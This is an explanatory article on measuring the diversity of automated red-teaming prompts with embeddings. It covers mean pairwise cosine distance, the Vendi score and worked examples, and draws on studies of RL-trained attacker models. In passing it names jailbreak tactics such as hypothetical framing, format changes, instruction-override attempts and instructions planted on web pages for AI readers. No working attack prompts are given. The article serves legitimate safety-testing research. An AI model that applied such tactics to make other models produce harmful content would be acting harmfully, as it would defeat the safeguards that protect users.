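# Embedding-based diversity measures for test prompts and model responses

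## From a set of texts to a diversity number

A text diversity measure assigns a number to a set of texts, and the number rises as the texts differ more. Older measures count repeated words and phrases. Newer ones use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. Researchers use these measures to check training data and to compare human with machine writing. They also use them in safety testing, where a program can write thousands of test prompts for a language model and a developer needs to know whether those prompts probe the model in different ways or repeat the same test.

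### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before others do. With language models, people at first wrote the hostile prompts by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave that job to a second language model, in a loop that later systems have kept. An attacker model writes test prompts, or attacks. The target model, the one being tested, answers each prompt. A judge, either a classifier or another language model, then labels each answer as harmful or not. In the paper's main experiment, the attacker was given only a one-line prompt and wrote half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Of these questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

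Many later systems use the judge's verdict as a reward to train the attacker to get better at causing failures. OpenAI trains its red-teaming model GPT-Red this way against a group of defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing the task they had started.

The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of attackers that write as different personas, defines it as the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, with a judge model deciding which ones succeeded. Some papers allow several tries. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports both the success rate of the first attack on each topic and the share of topics where at least one of eight attacks works.

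An attacker can score well on any of these rates by finding one prompt that works and repeating it. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker with reinforcement learning, its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the earlier rate. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. Later attackers trained only on success narrow their prompts in much the same way, as *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports of its own. A developer could fix that one weakness and see the success rate fall, but learn very little about the rest of the model.

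Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, distinguish how often a target breaks from how many ways there are to break it. They cite results from another red-teaming system, ASPIRE, which ran one search that only exploited what already worked and one that only explored. The exploiting search succeeded more often (45.5% against 40.0%) but found 24 unique vulnerabilities, compared with 81 for the exploring search.

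Damianakis and Psounis care about the count because robustness is a worst-case property. A target is only as strong as its resistance to the attack it handles worst, so a test that leaves out some kinds of attack will overstate the target's strength unless the weakest point is among the kinds it includes. In their example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to keep to a single kind of disguise. Presumably the unrestricted attacker could have used that disguise too, but did not use it enough. Repetition also does harm later, because developers train the next model on the attacks that worked. In one study they cite, researchers added machine-written attacks that clustered on two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

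Varied attacks are also of no use if they fail. OpenAI notes that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work. A diversity figure therefore belongs beside the success rate, but even large projects may lack such a figure. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, bases its claim of strong diversity on "qualitative inspection".

### Four steps and four choices

*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that computes 22 diversity measures from embeddings. For most such measures, the researcher decides what counts as one text, embeds each text, computes how similar the texts are to one another, and reduces those similarities to one number. The choices made at each step can change that number.

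**The unit of text.** When an attack consists of one message, the unit is normally that message, after some filtering. Tava admits an attack only if it has at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters and does not open with a stock refusal, since refusals would otherwise make an attacker look more varied than it is. When an attack runs over several messages, the unit might be one message or the whole conversation. Most embedding models drop any text beyond a maximum length, so two long documents that differ only near the end can receive the same embedding. The tool by Su and colleagues can avoid this by embedding a long text in pieces and pooling the results.

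**The embedding model.** Embedding models differ in which texts they place close together, so the choice of model determines which kind of difference the diversity number measures. Su and colleagues compared human and machine essays on the same topics, about 800 of each. With a model built to capture meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for the human set and 0.824 for the machine set. With a model built to capture style, it was 0.348 for the human set and 0.089 for the machine set. The machine essays were about as varied in meaning as the human ones but much more uniform in style, which the first model alone would not have shown.

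**The similarity matrix.** The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose an embedding model used only two numbers per text (real ones use hundreds) and gave these embeddings to three questions:

- "How do I bake bread?" u = (3, 4)
- "What is a good recipe for a loaf?" v = (4, 3)
- "How do I mend a bicycle tyre?" w = (−3, 4)

To get the cosine, multiply the matching coordinates, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two embeddings:

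cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

The same calculation gives a similarity of 7/25 = 0.28 for u and w, and 0 for v and w, which are at a right angle. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, so the distance is 0.04 between the two questions about bread and 1 between the texts about the loaf and the tyre. Similarity depends only on direction, so a text at (6, 8) has a similarity of exactly 1 with the text at (3, 4), although its embedding is twice as long. Embeddings that point in opposite directions have the lowest possible similarity, −1, and the greatest possible distance, 2.

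The similarity matrix is the table of all these values:

| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | 1 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| **v** | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| **w** | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are all 1 because every text is identical to itself, and the entries above the diagonal repeat those below it. A set of n texts therefore has n(n − 1)/2 separate similarities, or 3 for this set and 499,500 for a thousand prompts.

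At this step the researcher also chooses which texts to compare. Tava had an attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours, and compared attacks only with others aimed at the same behaviour, which gives 28 pairs per behaviour and 728 in all. If he had put all 208 attacks into one matrix, there would have been 21,528 pairs, about 97% of them between attacks on different behaviours. The diversity number would then have depended mostly on how much the 26 behaviours differ, and the attacker did not choose the behaviours.

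*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 ways of turning embeddings into a single score and sorts them into four families. Distance-based measures aggregate the distances between pairs of texts, for instance by averaging them. Distribution-based measures, of which the Vendi score is the best known, compute a quantity such as entropy. Graph-based measures link the texts into a network and summarise its structure. Geometry-based measures describe the space that the embeddings occupy, and some of them use the embeddings directly, without a similarity matrix. A diversity score means little without its formula, because different measures can give substantially different results on the same data and the same name can refer to different formulas. For example, "remote-clique" is the sum of the pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another.

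### Variety, balance and disparity

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) compared definitions of diversity from ecology and economics and found that each combines some of the same three properties. Variety is the number of kinds in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another.

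A set of a thousand attacks that uses ten tactics has more variety than one that uses two. If 991 of the attacks use one tactic and the other nine tactics appear once each, the variety is still ten but the balance is very poor. If all ten tactics are slight variations on role-play, the disparity is low, however evenly the attacker uses them.

The properties depend on one another. Stirling points out that twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Similarly, splitting "renewable energy" into wind, solar, hydro, tidal and biomass increases the variety in a list of electricity sources, although no power station has changed. Counting kinds, or measuring how evenly items fall into them, requires a judgement of disparity, because someone must first decide which differences are large enough to separate one kind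 from another.

Stirling's own formula brings the properties together:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of different kinds i and j, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them and pᵢ and pⱼ are their shares of the whole. For example, a country that takes 90% of its power from one source and 5% from each of two others, with every source at distance 1 from the others, has a D of 0.0925. A second country that uses three more similar sources equally, each at distance 0.5 from the others, has a D of about 0.167. The second country is more diverse by this measure because its better balance outweighs its lower disparity.

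Stirling doubts that any single index could combine properties such as disparity and balance in a uniquely correct way, and he adds exponents to the formula so that users can change the weights. Raising the distances to the power zero removes disparity from the calculation, and doing the same to the shares removes balance. He offers the formula as a tool for seeing how the result depends on these choices.

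Su and colleagues list three ways to sort texts into categories: use existing labels, cluster the embeddings, or treat every text as its own category. They add that some differences, such as formality, are a matter of degree and don't fit well into any set of categories. Most embedding-based measures don't use categories. They turn the embeddings into one number that combines variety, balance and disparity, and in Su and colleagues' benchmark no measure responded to only one of these properties.

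### Topic, tactic and wording

Two attacks can also differ in goal, tactic or wording. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an attack's goal from its style or tactics. The goal, or topic, is the content or behaviour that the attack asks for; other papers call it the intent. Some goals in the study are harmless in themselves, such as getting a chatbot to tell users that they have won a car, or to urge them to exercise every day, when they asked about something else. The tactic is the way the request is framed or disguised. An attacker who wants the exercise advice could address an open instruction to any AI that reads a web page, or could write a story in which a character gives the advice. "Urge the user to exercise" and "persuade the user to exercise" share a goal and a tactic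 and differ only in wording.

A set can vary widely in one of these and little in another. Beutel and colleagues show two attacks from a trained attacker that ask for harmful content on entirely different subjects, both in the form of a satirical opinion piece. The pair covers two topics but uses only one tactic.

Wording is the easiest of the three to vary and usually the least informative. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, so they penalized length. Damianakis and Psounis also warn that surface edits can inflate embedding distances. They report that Google rewards the red-teaming system for Gemini 4 for new manipulation techniques, not new wordings.

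The line between tactic and wording is not always clear. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division into intent, strategy and content, but it counts an attack's persona, framing and output format as content, and many people would call a persona a tactic. The number of tactics also depends on how finely one divides them. The taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use has six classes of attack, divided into 34 techniques and then into 132 sub-techniques. Ten attacks could use ten different sub-techniques and still belong to one class, which is the same problem as in Stirling's beetle example.

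### Two toy sets

Two small invented sets make it possible to compare the measures by hand. Each contains six prompts, and therefore 15 pairs.

Set A has two groups of three prompts. Prompts in the same group have a similarity of 0.9, and prompts from different groups have a similarity of 0.1. For example, one group could be three rewordings of a question about bread, and the other three rewordings of a question about bicycles.

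| Set A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **2** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **3** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **4** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **5** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **6** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Every pair of prompts in Set B has a similarity of 0.42, so the prompts don't form groups. The matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.42 everywhere else. Six questions about different aspects of cooking might have a matrix roughly like this.

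Either set could be called more diverse. The bread and bicycle prompts in Set A are further apart than any two prompts in Set B. But a tester who has run one prompt from each group in Set A has little reason to run the other four, while every prompt in Set B still adds something after the tester has run the other five.

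## Mean pairwise cosine distance

The simplest way to reduce a similarity matrix to one number is to average it. Mean pairwise cosine distance is the average cosine distance over all pairs of different texts in a set:

mean distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the n texts, and the sum includes each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs once. The three questions about bread and bicycles have distances of 0.04, 0.72 and 1, so their mean distance is 0.587.

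In Set A, six of the 15 pairs are within a group, at a distance of 0.1, and nine are between groups, at 0.9. The mean is (6 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.9) / 15 = 0.58. In Set B, every pair is at a distance of 0.58, so the mean is also 0.58. The measure gives the same score to two tight groups and to six prompts that are all moderately different.

### A shortcut through the average embedding

The reason for the tie becomes clear from a shorter way of computing the score. First scale every embedding to length 1. This leaves the cosines unchanged, and the cosine of two embeddings is now just their dot product. Then add up all the embeddings and square the length of the sum:

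‖x₁ + … + xₙ‖² = n + Σ xᵢ · xⱼ (over all i ≠ j)

The n comes from each embedding multiplied by itself, and the rest is every similarity in the set, counted twice. If m is the average embedding, the left side equals n²‖m‖². The mean similarity is therefore (n²‖m‖² − n) / (n(n − 1)), and one minus that is

mean distance = n / (n − 1) × (1 − ‖m‖²)

For the three questions, the scaled embeddings are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.267, 0.733), which has a squared length of 0.609, and 1.5 × (1 − 0.609) gives 0.587 as before.

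Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, give the same identity in terms of similarity. They used it to score all 6.06 million comments in a Reddit corpus from sums of embeddings, without comparing them pair by pair. The identity also implies that a large set can't score much above 1, because ‖m‖² is never negative, although a single pair can be at a distance of 2.

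Mean pairwise cosine distance depends only on the length of the set's average embedding, so very different sets can get the same score. If an attacker writes 500 copies each of two attacks whose embeddings are at right angles, the mean distance is 0.50. A thousand different attacks, each with a similarity of 0.5 to every other, also score 0.50. The measure can therefore miss an attacker that collapses onto two templates, although it will detect a collapse onto one.

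The mean can also fall when a set gains a new kind of attack. Two attacks whose embeddings are at right angles have a mean distance of 1. Adding a third attack with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to each lowers the mean to 0.67, even though the third attack differs from both.

### Distance from earlier attacks

An attacker in training writes its attacks one at a time, so rewarding variety requires a score for each new attack. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added such a score to the attacker's reward, using the negative of the new attack's cosine similarity to all its earlier attacks. The reward also included a penalty for repeated phrases. The resulting attacker drew about as many toxic replies from a small model, GPT-2, as one trained on success alone, and its attacks were more varied in wording and embedding distance.

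An alternative is to compare the new attack only with the most similar earlier one. The two scores come apart when the prompts of Set A arrive in order:

| Prompt added to Set A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest earlier prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average distance from all earlier prompts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.58 |

In Set B, every entry in both rows would be 0.58. Prompt 5 only rewords prompt 4, but its average distance from the earlier prompts is 0.7, higher than for any prompt in Set B. Its nearest-prompt score is 0.1.

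*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the whole-history reward gets worse as the history grows. If an attacker has written t attacks and then nearly copies the latest one, the copy's average similarity to the history is at most about 2/(t + 1) higher than the original's, and this difference tends to zero as t grows. Suppose an attack has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 999 earlier ones. An exact copy has an average similarity of 0.1009, so it earns almost the same reward as the original. The attacker would have to write about 125 copies before the average reached 0.2. An attacker that has found one outlier can therefore keep repeating it with little loss of reward.

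To fix this, they average over only the 16 most similar earlier attacks. Once there are 16 near-copies of an attack, the average for another copy covers only those near-copies, so its reward is close to the minimum.

The algebra is sound for an average, but Hong and colleagues print their reward as a sum over the history. With a sum, every repetition lowers the reward by a full point, though that point is a smaller part of the total when the history is longer. The experimental support is also modest. With attack success rates held near 69%, Zhao and colleagues trained one attacker on its 16 nearest neighbours and another on the whole history, three times each. The whole-history attacker had the higher mean pairwise distance (0.411 against 0.391) and scored lower on the three other diversity measures in the comparison, but several of these gaps are within the reported errors. Zhao and colleagues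 point out that the whole-history reward targets the mean distance. Because the attacker trained on almost the same quantity, its higher mean distance is weak evidence of variety.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that rewarding distance between embeddings does not necessarily produce variety in attack style or harm category.

### Other choices of pairs

Some papers report one minus an average cosine similarity but average over only some of the pairs. *AutoRed* (2025), a framework for generating free-form attacks, uses chosen pairs, each made up of either two generated attacks or a generated attack and a seed prompt. The seed version measures how far the attacks are from the seeds, not from one another, so a set that paired every seed with the same attack could still score well.

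*PersonaTeaming* also uses seeds, which in its case are the prompts that the attacker rewrites. For each successful prompt, it takes the difference between the prompt's embedding and its seed's embedding, then averages the straight-line distance between those differences. This measures how differently the attacker changed its seeds and discounts variety already in the seeds.

Printed formulas also need checking. The formula in *PLAGUE* (2025), a framework for attacks that run over several messages, divides each dot product by the squared lengths of the embeddings, which gives the cosine only if those lengths are 1. Zhao and colleagues' printed formula for their diversity metric divides by the number of texts instead of the number of pairs. They can't have computed it that way, because with a thousand texts the result would usually be far outside the range they report.

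### Pooled and within-topic distance

The choice of whether to compare attacks on different topics matters more than any of these details, because the attacker often does not choose the topics. If the two groups in Set A are two topics, the mean distance is 0.58 over all pairs and 0.1 over pairs within a topic.

The difference grows with the number of topics. At the same distances, 26 topics with eight attacks on each would have a pooled mean of 0.873. If the eight attacks on each topic were identical, the within-topic mean would fall to zero, but the pooled mean would fall only to 0.870.

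Averaging within topics solves this, but it measures only how many ways the attacker has of asking for one thing, not the range of tactics across the whole set. An attacker that used a different tactic for each of 26 topics, and repeated it eight times, would score zero. One that rotated through the same eight tactics on every topic would score well, despite using fewer tactics in total. A tester who wants to know the full range needs another measure.

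*PLAGUE* also averages within topics, over pairs of attacks with the same harmful target. It counts a topic only if at least two attacks on it succeeded, so two attackers may be scored on different sets of topics. It compares full dialogues, including the target model's replies, so varied replies can raise the attacker's score.

### Tava's three training runs

Tava tracked within-topic distance during an attacker's training because he wanted to reproduce a result from *Learning to Attack and Defend*, where reinforcement learning narrowed an attacker to a few framings. That study tested two ways to make the attacker's word choice less predictable. One raised diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant tactic in place.

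In each of three runs, Tava trained an attacker (the open model Qwen2.5-14B) and its target model (Phi-4-mini) against each other for 12 rounds, with two updates to the attacker and one to the target in every round. The attacker earned a reward only for success. After each update it wrote its eight attacks for each of the 26 behaviours, none of which had played a part in its training. Tava embedded the attacks with bge-large-en-v1.5, a general-purpose embedding model, and computed d_b, the mean cosine distance among the attacks on behaviour b. His measure, Attack Diversity Retention, is the ratio

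ADR = Σ d_b(trained attacker) / Σ d_b(untrained attacker)

A value of 1 means the attacker has kept all of its original spread. A ratio is easier to interpret than a raw distance because embedding models differ in how far apart they place unrelated texts. In Liu and Shu's Reddit corpus, random pairs of comments had a mean similarity of 0.111 under one model and 0.924 under another.

Before training, Tava set a criterion for calling an attacker less diverse. The ratio and its whole 95% interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker's first-attempt success rate had to rise by at least ten percentage points. He also set limits on invalid attacks and on the target's refusals of harmless requests. He measured success against the original, untrained target so that changes in the target would not affect the rate. To calculate the intervals, he randomly resampled the list of behaviours 2,000 times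 and recomputed the ratio each time.

| Round | Run | ADR (95% interval) | Length-matched ADR (95% interval) | First-attack success, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.29 (1.17–1.39) | 4% → 42% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.86 (0.75–0.97) | 0% → 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | 0% → 35% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.755 (0.65–0.87) | 4% → 92% |
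| 8 | 2 | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.89 (0.80–1.01) | 0% → 38% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | 0.99 (0.86–1.12) | 0% → 58% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 4% → 85% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 (0.54–0.751) | 0% → 58% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) | 0% → 77% |

Only the three checks at round 12 met the criterion. By then the attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their original spread, and their first attempts worked on more than half of the behaviours. Judged by success rate alone, the attacker in every run would have looked much stronger.

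In two of the runs, the ratio rose before declining, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two. Over the 24 updates, its rank correlation with first-attack success ranged from −0.84 to −0.91. But both quantities also changed as training went on, so the correlation does not show that narrowing made the attacks more successful.

### Text length

Attacks also grew longer during training, and pairs of longer attacks tend to have smaller distances. Among the untrained attacker's pairs, the mean distance was 0.239 to 0.261 for the shortest third and 0.196 to 0.208 for the longest third, depending on the run. By the end of training, the average attack was 1.89, 1.16 and 2.07 times its original length in the three runs. The ratio would therefore be expected to fall somewhat even if the attackers had kept all their variety.

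Liu and Shu isolated the effect of length by cutting each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With BGE-base, a smaller relative of Tava's embedding model, the mean similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. The mean distance therefore fell by 29%, even though the comments' writers and subjects stayed the same. With another model, mpnet, the mean similarity stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

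As comments get longer, their BGE embeddings point more nearly in the direction that all the comments share, which makes the average embedding longer and the mean distance smaller. The size of this effect depends on the texts. For answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the similarity between BGE embeddings hardly changed with length, so no fixed correction for length could carry over to a set of attacks.

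Researchers disagree about why the embeddings of longer texts crowd together. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes much of the crowding to changes of subject within a text, combined with pooling, the step in which an embedding model merges the vectors for a text's parts into one. A long text that moves between subjects would then get an embedding near the middle of all the others. But length alone can evidently matter too, at least for some models. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that the questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a similarity of 0.06, and that repeating each question a hundred times raised it to 0.42, even though neither text changed subject.

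Tava controlled for length by comparing pairs of similar length. He divided the untrained attacker's pairs into three bands by average length, computed distances within each band, and weighted each band by its original share of the pairs. This raised the final ratios from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. By this estimate, length accounts for about a fifth of the apparent loss.

The true share could be larger, because the top band covers everything from 244 characters up, so attacks of 250 and 430 characters could count as matched. In runs 1 and 3, that band held at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs from the eleventh update on. Run 2 is more informative because its attacks grew by only 16%, and its length-matched ratio was still 0.68. All three matched intervals are below 1 at round 12, which supports some real narrowing, but all three also extend above 0.75. None of the runs would have met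 the criterion on the matched measure, which Tava added after fixing the design.

A second check, which can reuse saved embeddings, is to replace every comment with a random one of about the same length and recompute the score, keeping only the lengths from the original data. Liu and Shu applied this placebo to an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservative users' comments became more alike after late 2022 while liberal users' comments changed far less. The placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

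### Tactic labels and the decision to stop

Tava also looked at which tactics the successful attacks used. He wrote short descriptions of seven tactics and labeled each attack with the tactic whose description had the nearest embedding. Hypothetical framing, which covers fiction and thought experiments, accounted for 14.4% of the successes in the first three training batches and 63.2% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53.2% to 15.7%. The shift remained when he adjusted for length.

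The labels come from the same embedding model as the distances, so they can't independently confirm the narrowing. If the model places two different tactics close together, the labels and the distances will be wrong in the same way. An attack that combines several tactics also gets only one label. Tava had no human labels to compare with.

Even so, the labels illustrate that the measure doesn't capture how attacks are grouped. At the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of the successes in run 1. In run 3 it made up 32%, with contextual manipulation at 30%, format changes at 19% and attempts to override earlier instructions at 17%. The ratio was 0.64 for run 1 and 0.62 for run 3. The comparison is loose because the labels describe successful training attacks, while the ratios describe all valid attacks on the 26 test behaviours. But a developer who saw only the ratios would have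 thought the two attackers equally narrow.

The final ratios may also be somewhat too low because of when training ended. Tava had already seen all three intervals fall below 0.75 at update 22 when he decided, partly for budget reasons, to stop after round 12. The ratio could change a lot between updates. In run 1 it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 in two updates before falling again. Stopping soon after a series of low values makes it more likely that the last value is low by chance. The intervals do not account for this, which is why Tava calls them nominal. He drew new attacks for the final checks, but from the same attackers and for the same behaviours, and between 47% and 74% of the texts had already appeared at the previous checkpoint. A separate set of 208 behaviours, reserved for testing, remains unused.

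## The Vendi score

Mean pairwise cosine distance gives Sets A and B the same score because averaging discards the pattern of similarities. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2023) proposed a measure that keeps more of this pattern and expresses diversity as an effective number. If a thousand attacks have a Vendi score of 12, they are about as diverse as twelve attacks with nothing in common. The measure uses the formula for von Neumann entropy from quantum mechanics, and "Vendi" is short for "von Neumann diversity".

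### From similarities to an effective number

The calculation has five steps:

1. Build the similarity matrix K for the n texts.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the n eigenvalues of K/n, called λ₁ to λₙ.
4. Compute their Shannon entropy, H = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, counting 0 ln 0 as 0.
5. Take the exponential, so that the Vendi score is e^H.

Multiplying a list of numbers by a square matrix gives a new list of the same length, usually with different proportions between the numbers. For a few lists, called eigenvectors, the matrix only multiplies every number by the same factor, which is called the eigenvalue.

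The eigenvectors of Set A are simple enough to find by hand:

- **Six ones.** Every row of K adds up to 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.1, so K turns a list of six ones into a list of six 3.1s. The eigenvalue is 3.1.
- **(1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1).** This list contrasts the bread prompts with the bicycle prompts. The first row gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.5, and the other rows give 2.5 or −2.5 to match, so the eigenvalue is 2.5.
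- **(1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0).** This list contrasts two rewordings of the bread question, and its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. There are four independent contrasts of this kind, two in each group.

Dividing by 6 gives 0.517, 0.417 and four eigenvalues of 0.017. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is 1 for K/n, so these can be treated as shares of a whole. Shannon entropy, H, measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is 0 when one share is the whole and ln k when there are k equal shares. The Vendi score is the exponential of H, so k equal shares give a score of k. For Set A, H is 0.979 and the Vendi score is 2.66.

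In Set B, the vector of six ones is again an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1 + 5 × 0.42 = 3.1. The five independent contrasts between prompts each have eigenvalue 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The eigenvalues of K/6 are then one of 0.517 and five of 0.097, which give a score of 4.35.

The two sets have the same largest eigenvalue because it depends only on the mean similarity, which is the same for both. They differ in how the remaining 0.483 is divided. In Set A, the contrast between bread and bicycles takes 0.417, and the four contrasts between rewordings share 0.067. In Set B, the five contrasts have equal shares, so the entropy is higher.

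The lowest score is 1, which occurs when all the texts are identical. Every entry of K is then 1, so K/n has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0. The highest score is n, which occurs when every pair of texts has a similarity of 0, so K/n has n eigenvalues of 1/n.

The Vendi score also separates other sets that the mean distance could not. A set with 500 copies each of two attacks at right angles scores 2, while a set of 1,000 attacks with a pairwise similarity of 0.5 scores 63. If a set contains two attacks at right angles, adding a third with a similarity of 0.5 to each raises the Vendi score from 2 to 2.49, whereas it lowered the mean distance.

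The pooled Vendi score also reflects variety within topics better than the pooled mean distance does. In the earlier example of 26 topics with eight attacks on each, the pooled Vendi score is 38.2. If the eight attacks on each topic become identical, it drops to 24.1, while the pooled mean distance hardly changes. But most of the pooled score still comes from differences between topics. Friedman and Dieng prove that when groups of equal size have nothing in common, the pooled score is the number of groups multiplied by the geometric mean of their separate scores.

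They found a real case of the same kind when they scored 2,500 molecules from each of eight molecule-generating programs, using a standard chemical measure of similarity. The output of a hidden Markov model had a mean dissimilarity of 0.871, among the highest, but a Vendi score of only 250.9, while the other seven programs scored between 475 and 537. The model had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, but the mean dissimilarity was still high because the clusters were far apart.

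### The limit set by the embedding dimension

With cosine similarity and embeddings of length 1, each eigenvalue of K/n is the average squared coordinate of the embeddings along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The Vendi score is then the effective number of directions that the embeddings occupy.

A space of d dimensions has only d perpendicular directions, so the score can't exceed d. The scaled embeddings form a matrix X with n rows and d columns, and K = XXᵀ. If XXᵀa = λa for some list a, multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀa) = λ(Xᵀa). Every non-zero eigenvalue of XXᵀ is therefore also an eigenvalue of XᵀX. Since XᵀX has only d rows and columns, at most d eigenvalues are non-zero, and the score reaches its maximum of d when all d are equal.

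The three questions about bread and bicycles can score at most 2, rather than 3, because their embeddings have only two numbers each. Their eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give a score of 1.89.

Real text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and scores usually stay far below the limit. Friedman and Dieng used image embeddings with 2,048 dimensions, and the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard photo collection in ten classes, scored only 19.5.

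Two opposite embeddings also get the same Vendi score as two identical ones. Their similarity is −1, but they lie along the same line, so their score is 1 even though their cosine distance is the greatest possible. With this kernel, two texts count as wholly different when their embeddings are at right angles. The problem matters little in practice if an embedding model rarely produces strongly negative similarities.

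Using the smaller matrix, XᵀX, also reduces computation. Finding the eigenvalues of K takes on the order of n³ steps, so doubling the number of prompts multiplies the work by about eight. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) notes that researchers typically stop at 20,000 items for this reason. Working from XᵀX takes on the order of d²n steps, which only doubles when the number of prompts doubles. For 100,000 prompts and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, K has ten billion entries and XᵀX has about a million.

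### The order of the score

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the measure to a family with a setting q, called the order:

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The exponent's denominator is zero at q = 1, but the formula approaches the ordinary Vendi score as q approaches 1. Raising the order q shifts weight from rare items to common ones. At order 0, the score is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, however small they are. At infinite order, it is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, so only the dominant pattern affects it.

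At order 2, the exponent is −1 and the score is 1/Σ λᵢ². The sum of the squared eigenvalues of a similarity matrix equals the sum of its squared entries, and the entries of K/n are the similarities divided by n. So

VS₂ = 1 / ((1/n²) Σ kᵢⱼ²)

which is one divided by the mean squared similarity over all n² entries of K, including the diagonal. For Set A, the squares add up to 6 × 1 + 12 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 15.9, so the score is 36/15.9 = 2.26. For Set B, they add up to 6 + 30 × 0.1764 = 11.292, and the score is 3.19. Ospanov and Farnia call this version RKE, for Rényi kernel entropy.

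This formula also explains why the two sets differ. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Sets A and B have the same mean similarity, but the similarities in Set A vary more, which lowers its score.

The table also includes an earlier example, a set of a thousand attacks in which one tactic appears 991 times and nine others appear once each. In this example, attacks with the same tactic count as identical, and attacks with different tactics count as having nothing in common. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that under those conditions the non-zero eigenvalues are the tactics' shares of the set.

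| Order | Set A | Set B | 991 attacks with one tactic, 9 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 4.35 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 3.19 | 1.02 |
| ∞ | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.01 |

Scores never rise as the order increases. Sets A and B have equal scores at order 0, because all six prompts differ at least slightly, and at infinite order, because the two sets have the same largest eigenvalue.

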